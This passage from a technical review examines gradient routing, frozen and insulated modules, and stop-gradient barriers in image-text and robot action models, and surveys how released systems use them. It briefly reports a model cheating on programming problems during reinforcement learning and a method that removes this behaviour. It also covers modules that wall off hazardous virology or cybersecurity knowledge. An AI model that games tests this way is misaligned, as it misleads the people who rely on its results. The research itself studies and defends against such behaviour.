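The value is always h, but the gradient is multiplied by m. The mask is in effect a stop-gradient that depends on the data. An engineer could use it to let text about viruses update only certain neurons.

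A mask controls which data change a parameter, but not what the parameter ends up doing. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, both weights start at 0, and the target is always 4. Type-A examples update only a₁, and type-B examples update only a₂. If the type-B examples come first, they raise a₂ to 4. The type-A examples then produce no error, so a₁ stays at 0 and contributes nothing to the output, even on type-A examples.

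*Memorization Sinks* (2025), which uses masks to isolate text that a model memorizes, argues the opposite for a simplified network. It reasons that a repeated example is stored only in the parameters reserved for it, because its gradient cannot change any others. That is true of what the network learns from the example itself, but the remaining parameters may learn the same thing from other data.

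Cloud and colleagues encountered this problem with handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each image into 32 numbers. Digits 0–4 could update only the top 16 numbers, and digits 5–9 only the bottom 16. To find out what the bottom half represented, they trained a separate decoder on it without changing the encoding. The table gives that decoder's average error per pixel:

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
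|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a main decoder for each set of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The penalties discourage both large values in the encoding and correlations between its halves. With both routing and penalties, the bottom half could reproduce the digits 5–9 but gave nearly the same picture for every image of 0–4. Routing without the penalties did not produce this split.

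The last row is the most informative about barriers because it shows that a module can be useful for a kind of data it was completely isolated from in training. An autoencoder that had never trained on the digits 0–4 represented them just as well as the digits it had trained on, probably because all digits are made of similar strokes.

### How related skills end up in the chosen parameters

The overlap between skills can also help gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that training on the word "California" could update only one of the internal features that layers pass to each other. Afterward, the words most aligned with that feature also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although their updates had not been restricted. The researchers call this absorption.

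The example with two weights shows how this could work. If labeled type-A examples come first, they raise a₁ to 4. Later unlabeled type-A examples have no mask and could update both weights, but their error is already zero, so a₂ stays at 0 and deleting a₁ removes the whole skill. If the unlabeled examples come first, both weights rise to 2, and deleting a₁ removes only half the skill.

Absorption would be useful because developers can rarely label all the data they want to isolate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. Afterward, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. That fraction shrank as the models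 grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish. But in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests with two adapters on a frozen model, and they consider their own evidence for absorption weak.

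### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave language models small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for approved laboratories. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module closely matched the effect of leaving its subject out of the training data.

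The researchers compare each model with an ordinary one that trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text in a field as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, a model scored 0.61 on one topic with that topic's module switched off, and a model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Neither score is near zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any topic.

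When only half of the training data had labels, the fields that were supposed to be missing scored 0.60 with this method and 0.85 with data filtering. Filtering leaves the unlabeled text in the training set, so the whole model learns from it.

The barrier in the 800-million-parameter version was not strict. Text from each of the four fields always updated that field's module, but about half the time it also updated the shared weights. Removing a module still removed most of the model's ability in that field. A complete barrier is therefore not necessary for a module to specialize, nor does it guarantee that one will.

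With full labels, LoRA adapters on a frozen model worked about as well as the modules, but they did worse when several were active at once, as in the earlier example with two adapters.

A related method starts from an existing mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts while the shared layers stay frozen. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts, and they are switched off during training on general text so that the model learns to work without them.

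Gradient routing reduces performance. It significantly lowered accuracy in an image classifier that Cloud and colleagues trained, and in a small story model, performance on other topics fell further as more data was routed. Shilov and colleagues estimated the penalty for their version at 5% to 6% of training compute. Ward and colleagues often found that gradient routing did worse on the intended task than simpler methods, possibly because the adapter they later deleted had learned some useful skills.

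### An action module that never saw a task

A frozen module can also get a clear role from its earlier training. *Decoupled Action Expert* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied Diffusion Policy, a robot controller that turns random noise into movements, much like the action expert in a VLA. The controller's backbone generates the movement, and a conditioning pathway supplies camera information and, in some tests, an instruction.

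They first trained the backbone to generate the path of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints, without images or instructions. They then froze it and trained a new conditioning pathway on the robot's tasks. The table compares success rates on two simulated benchmarks with those from normal training:

| Backbone | Conditioning | MimicGen: normal | MimicGen: frozen | LIBERO: normal | LIBERO: frozen |
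|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 244 million parameters | FiLM | 63.6% | 62.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Simple network, 5 million parameters | FiLM | 65.9% | 61.2% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Transformer | Cross-attention | 60.4% | 19.4% | 76.4% | 5.9% |

With FiLM, the conditioning pathway multiplies each backbone feature by one number and adds another. For example, it can turn a feature of 2 into 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The frozen backbones with FiLM never trained on a task but kept most of their performance, so the task-specific knowledge must have been in the conditioning pathway.

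The backbone still contributed to the robot's success. When Zhou and colleagues froze a convolutional backbone with random weights, the robot failed every time. But a backbone trained only on hand paths, without joint angles, did as well as the original (62.2%), and one trained on about 76,000 recordings from unrelated tasks did slightly better (63.8%). The backbone seems to learn how robot arms move in general.

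The failure with cross-attention could have come from the transformer rather than the conditioning, so the researchers tried seven kinds of conditioning with the same transformer. Under normal training, all seven had success rates between 56% and 64%. Freezing the backbone lowered cross-attention from 61.3% to 19.8%, and it lowered a method that adds the conditions as extra tokens from 56.3% to 19.5%. The best method, which also rescales and shifts features, went from 64.0% to 64.5%. FiLM fell from 59.5% to 51.8%, so keeping the conditioning outside the backbone does not always preserve performance. Each figure comes from one training run, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of about 40 points.

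The researchers' explanation is that cross-attention processes the conditions with weights inside the backbone. Freezing the backbone leaves those weights set for joint angles, but they now receive image features. Retraining only those weights would test this explanation directly.

These results show that task knowledge can be kept out of the backbone, but not that it stays out when all the parts train together. The experiments also did not include a VLM. The experts in π0 and Knowledge Insulation attend to a VLM's features, so the same method might fail in those systems.

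### Testing what a module does

Ablation, which means removing or disabling a module, tests whether an ability depends on it, but the raw result can be misleading. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. This comparison is much better evidence that the neurons had a special role.

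Ablation also needs a control. Rossigneux and Haroun removed each group of neurons and compared the loss of accuracy on the categories that mainly used that group with the loss on all others. The difference was 11.0 points in their network, but it was also 10.6 points in an ordinary network whose layer they had divided into four arbitrary groups. Mutual information had differed 18-fold between the same two kinds of network, so by itself it greatly overstated how distinct the groups' functions were. In the next layer, the ablation results did support specialization, since the difference was 18.2 points in their network and 6.8 in the ordinary one.

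To stop a model from cheating on programming problems, Ward and colleagues routed examples of detected cheating to one adapter and deleted that adapter after training. The model then almost never cheated. In a control run, both adapters trained on all the examples, and deleting the same adapter left a cheating rate of about 22%, so routing was responsible for most of the effect.

An ability that disappears after ablation may only be hidden, so researchers also measure how quickly the model relearns it. Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of further training to recover it, the same number as a model that had never trained on articles about biology or closely related subjects. When they instead used a standard method to suppress the knowledge in a finished model, the model recovered it in only 50 steps.

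To show that a module has a single role, an engineer must also check that other abilities remain without it. Roland and colleagues did this by gradually increasing a module's strength from zero to full. Performance in the module's field returned to normal while general performance stayed the same. Switching a module off also mainly harmed performance on a small number of words specific to its field. This is strong evidence of a distinct role, although the researchers warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

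Swapping tests whether a module can be replaced by another that supposedly does the same job. If the backbones of two normally trained robot controllers contain no task knowledge, exchanging them should make little difference. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because two modules can have the same role but use different scales for the interface. In the two-parameter system, the weights 2 and 5 give an output of 10, and so do 4 and 2.5, but exchanging the second weights gives 5 and 20.

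Probing trains a separate decoder to find out what information a module's output contains. It can reveal leakage, as in concept models, but the module or the rest of the system may not use everything the decoder finds. For example, the autoencoder trained only on the digits 5–9 could represent 0–4, even though its task didn't involve them.

Gradient routing followed by controlled ablation gives the best evidence that an ability depends on a particular module. A frozen backbone that works across many tasks is evidence that the backbone holds little knowledge of any one task. A stop-gradient between a VLM and an action expert supports neither claim. To show that the VLM plans while the expert controls the motors, an engineer would have to change or disable each part and measure the effect.

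## How often released systems keep the barrier

Some published systems keep a barrier to the end of training, others remove it after a warm-up, and others train every part together from the start. The tables below cover named systems for which the developers or other researchers have described which modules were trained. They exclude versions built only for an experiment and classify each system by the last training stage described.

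### Models that take images

Brown and colleagues describe a shift from freezing the pretrained image encoder to training it. Flamingo, BLIP-2 and the 2023 VLM LLaVA kept the encoder frozen, while PaliGemma, released a year after LLaVA, updated it. Some newer models still freeze it. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer on October 26, 2026, and according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), its image encoder stayed frozen throughout training. Seventeen days later, Brown and colleagues, several of whom are also at Meta, published their evidence for training encoders together with the backbone.

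The encoder section of *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives no reason for freezing the encoder, but by a rough calculation, freezing it cuts the training computation for each image token by about 15%. The encoder has 1.8 billion parameters and processes four image patches for every token it sends to the language model, so each image token takes about 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 billion multiplications in the encoder. The language model's layers add about 25.2 billion. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, training both modules takes 3 × (7.2 + 25.2) ≈ 97 billion multiplications per image token, while training with the encoder frozen takes 7.2 + 3 × 25.2 ≈ 83 billion. Freezing saves nothing on text tokens because they skip the encoder.

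In a small project, saving memory can matter more than saving computation. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a Spanish-language cybersecurity model trained on two GPUs. Its developers keep the encoder frozen by default because this halves the memory needed for intermediate results. They also think the connector and language model can adapt enough while the encoder stays frozen, given how little data they have.

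Other developers freeze the encoder only at first. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the first vision stage trains a linear adapter while the image encoder and language model stay frozen. The second stage trains all the parameters, partly to align the encoder's features with those of a separate module that turns images into discrete tokens. Kumar and colleagues similarly advise fitting a new layer before changing pretrained features. A third stage connects a frozen audio encoder to the language model by training only an adapter on speech recognition. EmbeddingGemma 2, the search model from Schechter Vera and colleagues, also has a trained image encoder and a frozen audio encoder.

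*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a model whose image encoder trains throughout so that it can acquire Korean-centered abilities. A frozen encoder would be a handicap if it had originally been trained on few Korean signs or documents.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's image encoder from random weights, together with the language model, by predicting the next token, according to *MoonViT V2*, a page about the encoder. Kimi K3 therefore has no pretrained image encoder to protect. The encoder has 401 million parameters, in a model with 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

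Moonshot AI had already argued for early joint training in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). With a fixed total of image and text tokens, it got better results by mixing in a small share of images from the beginning than by adding images late. The paper also reports that joint training improves both image and text abilities. With the number of image-text examples fixed, Brown and colleagues similarly found that training on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run clearly lowered scores on visual questions.

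Some recent models have no separate image encoder. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a 975-billion-parameter model that converts images and audio into vectors and processes them in the same decoder as text. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that a few simple layers merge the pixels of each image patch into one vector. The decoder therefore has to do most of the visual processing, which leaves engineers little in the way of a separate vision module to freeze, replace or test.

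In experiments by Brown and colleagues, models without an encoder did worse on visual questions than models with one, even after the researchers added as many parameters to the backbone as the encoder had. The gap was largest on reading text and charts. But parameters reserved for images worked about as well in the backbone's earliest layers as in a separate encoder. The benefit seems to come from having parameters that only images use, and those parameters don't need a barrier during training.

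| System | Date | Main parts | Frozen modules | All parts trained together? | Barrier around the image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 2022 | Encoder, inserted layers, language model | Encoder and language model | No | Kept |
| BLIP-2 | 2023 | Encoder, Q-Former, language model | Encoder and language model | No | Kept |
| LLaVA | 2023 | Encoder, connector, language model | Encoder | No | Kept |
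| PaliGemma | 2024 | Encoder, connector, language model | None | Yes | None |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2025 | Image and audio encoders, projectors, adapters, language model | Language model throughout; image encoder in some stages | No | Warm-up |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | January 2026 | Encoder, adapter, language model | None | Yes | None |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | January 2026 | Image and audio encoders, adapters, language model | Image encoder and language model at first; audio encoder throughout | All except the audio encoder | Warm-up |
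| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Encoder, projector, language model | None | Yes | None |
| Inkling | July 2026 | Image and audio input layers, decoder | None described | Apparently | None |
| VectraYX-Vision-1B | August 2026 | Encoder, projector, language model | Encoder, by default | No | Kept |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | October 2026 | Image and audio encoders, text backbone | Audio encoder | All except the audio encoder | None |
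| Muse Glimmer | October 2026 | Encoder, adapter, language model | Encoder | No | Kept |

Five of the 12 systems keep the image encoder frozen, two freeze it only during a warm-up, and five have no barrier around it. All three systems from 2022 and 2023 kept it frozen, compared with two of the nine later systems. This fits the shift that Brown and colleagues describe, although their paper is also the source for how LLaVA and PaliGemma were trained.

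Barriers look more common if any frozen module counts as one. Eight of the 12 systems keep at least one encoder or language model frozen through the end of training. These include Phi-4-Multimodal, which freezes its language model, and the two systems that freeze only the audio encoder. The other four train everything together, though this is an assumption for Inkling, whose model card describes the training data but not the training stages.

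These 12 systems are not a representative sample. Widely used models such as Llama 3.2 Vision, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are missing, and a small cybersecurity model counts as much as Kimi K3. The count also excludes developers who publish nothing about their training. Gemma 4 is missing because the published descriptions appear to conflict. Schechter Vera and colleagues took pretrained encoders from that family, while Brown and colleagues list a 2026 Gemma model among those without an encoder. They may be describing different members of the family.

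### Robot and driving models

A VLA keeps the barrier if the action expert's loss never updates the VLM. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* reviews 89 works and compares 22 models on seven design axes, but gradient blocking is not one of them. The best starting point is a list by Hancock and colleagues of six VLAs that block the expert's gradient, four of which control cars and two of which control robots. The list does not distinguish a frozen VLM from an insulated one.

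The table adds four other systems: π0, its successor π0.7, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 series and Wall-OSS-0.5. The sizes for π0.5 and GR00T come from Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*

| System | Date | Parts | Training described | Does the expert's loss ever update the VLM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2024 | VLM, action expert | Coupled | Yes |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 400M image encoder, 2.6B language model, 300M expert | VLM alone, then with an insulated expert | No |
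| GR00T N1 series | From 2025 | VLM (2B in version N1.7), action module | Both modules train jointly | Unclear |
| MolmoAct2 | May 2026 | VLM and expert, 36 layers each | VLM alone, then with an insulated expert, then coupled | Yes, in the last stage |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | May 2026 | 3B VLM, action expert | Coupled, including in fine-tuning | Yes |
| π0.7 | By October 2026 | VLM, action expert | A version of the π0.5 recipe | Unclear |
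| Alpamayo-R1 | By November 2026 | VLM, action expert | Insulated | No |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | By November 2026 | VLM, action expert | Frozen or insulated | No |
| SpanVLA | By November 2026 | VLM, action expert | Frozen or insulated | No |
| UniDriveVLA | By November 2026 | VLM, action expert | Frozen or insulated | No |

It is unclear whether GR00T N1 keeps the barrier. The survey reports that its VLM and action module train jointly, but modules can train jointly with a stop-gradient between them or with part of the VLM frozen. Hancock and colleagues describe π0.7 as scaling up the recipe with FAST tokens, which suggests that π0.7 is insulated too, but they don't include it in their list.

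Of the eight systems with a clear answer, five keep the barrier, one removes it in the last stage, and two never have one. Six of the eight come from a list of systems chosen because they use barriers, so these counts don't show that most VLAs use them. MolmoAct2 is on the same list, but Hancock and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that its gradient setting changes when it is fine-tuned for one robot. The others could also have a later stage that the list does not cover, so even the five may not have kept their barriers.

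Hancock and colleagues also record what else each of the six systems trains its VLM to do. Five train it to answer questions about images, four train it to predict action tokens, and three do both. Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA block the expert's gradient without using action tokens, the combination that did worst in the controlled driving tests. Both systems differ from the tested models in many other ways, so this result doesn't show that they drive badly.

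Some robot systems have a stronger barrier, which the table does not show. In designs that the survey calls hierarchical, one model produces a plan in a form people can read, and a separately trained controller carries it out. Hi Robot writes short text subtasks for a π0 controller. HAMSTER draws a two-dimensional path for the robot's hand to follow. Because these paths are easy to label, HAMSTER can learn to draw them from inexpensive data recorded outside the robot's own setting.

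Outsiders cannot tell which pattern some commercial systems follow. According to the survey, Google's Gemini Robotics runs a VLM in the cloud and an action decoder on the robot, but its developers have not described how the two are connected or trained.

### How MolmoAct2 removes its barrier

*MolmoAct2* (2026) describes three stages of training:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Fine-tuning for one robot |
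|---|---|---|---|
| Action expert | Not attached | Trains | Trains |
| Does the expert's loss update the VLM? | There is no expert | No | Yes |
| VLM's own training | Text and action tokens | Text and action tokens | Action tokens |
| General image and text data | 10% of examples | Included | None |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 for the main versions |
| GPU-hours | About 5,760 | About 2,304 | About 1,152 to 2,304 |

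In post-training the VLM is insulated, but its own losses still update it, so it is not frozen. *From Recovery to Drop-off* describes it as frozen at this stage, which the developers' report contradicts.

The expert receives the VLM's keys and values through a connecting layer, which the expert's loss trains in both later stages. In fine-tuning, that loss also updates the VLM.

MolmoAct2 explains both choices. It argues that training a VLM and an expert together from the start would be needlessly difficult, because the model would have to learn action tokens, interpret new kinds of input and produce continuous movement all at once. When the model is later fine-tuned for one robot, blocking the gradient no longer gives a consistent gain.

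That is a reason to drop a precaution, but it isn't evidence that coupling works better. It agrees with the driving experiment in which coupling made no real difference to route progress once the VLM had learned about actions. The expert has also had 100,000 training steps by then, so its gradients no longer come from random weights.

Fine-tuning removes both the barrier and the general image and text data, each of which protects the VLM. If the VLM loses some of its broader knowledge, tests on the target robot's tasks may not reveal it. Lower learning rates provide milder protection. The language model's rate is a fifth of the expert's and the image encoder's is a tenth, so both tend to change more slowly than the expert.

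The sequence makes sense if the post-trained model is meant for reuse. Its makers chose a broad mixture of robots and tasks for post-training and say that preparing one model for every robot would take too long. A fine-tuned copy is used on one robot, so damage to its other abilities matters less.

### The case against a barrier

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* describes a model deliberately trained without a stop-gradient from the start. The action expert's gradient reaches the VLM through the attention they share, and every module also trains during fine-tuning. The model still looks modular on a diagram, because the VLM and the action expert have separate weights at every layer, and discrete and continuous action tokens cannot attend to each other.

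They argue that a barrier prevents training on precise movements from shaping the VLM, which holds most of the model's parameters. They also compared the gradients from the different kinds of training and, by this measure, found little conflict for a barrier to prevent. The gradients from action tokens and from the expert tended to point in similar directions, while the gradient from image and text data was nearly perpendicular to both. When two gradients are perpendicular, such as (3, 0) and (0, 2), a small step along the first leaves the second loss almost unchanged.

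*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* starts from the opposite concern, that the expert's new weights will interfere with the pretrained ones. Both positions are about how well the robot performs. The reasons for freezing or training image encoders similarly concern accuracy, memory or new abilities such as handling Korean. None of these reasons involves people needing to know what each module does.

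*MolmoAct2* comes closest to that idea. It assigns scene understanding to the VLM and movement to the expert, and describes the interface between them as modular. But its developers removed the barrier when it stopped improving performance. Developers who adopt a barrier for performance have little reason to keep it once it stops helping, even if it would help someone else understand the system.

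### What users can change after release

Freezing is a setting in a training program, and released weights do not enforce it. Meta released Muse Glimmer's full-precision weights under a license that lets users fine-tune and extend the model, so anyone with enough hardware can train the encoder that Meta kept frozen. Thinking Machines Lab offers a paid service for fine-tuning Inkling, and X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5* links to a training guide for people with their own robot data. Hancock and colleagues trained the released MolmoAct2 further with coupling.

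According to the survey, robotics developers by default fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA) on the robot that will use it. A barrier that was still in place at release may therefore be missing from the copy that controls the robot.

Checking whether a module was frozen is easier than checking whether it was insulated. A frozen module's weights match the original's, and anyone who has both sets can compare them. Google's claim that EmbeddingGemma 2 has the same audio encoder as Gemma 4 is testable this way because the Gemma 4 weights are public. An insulated VLM changes under its own losses, so its final weights differ from the original whether or not the expert's gradient reached it. To find out whether the gradient reached it, an engineer needs the training code or a detailed account from the people who ran the training.
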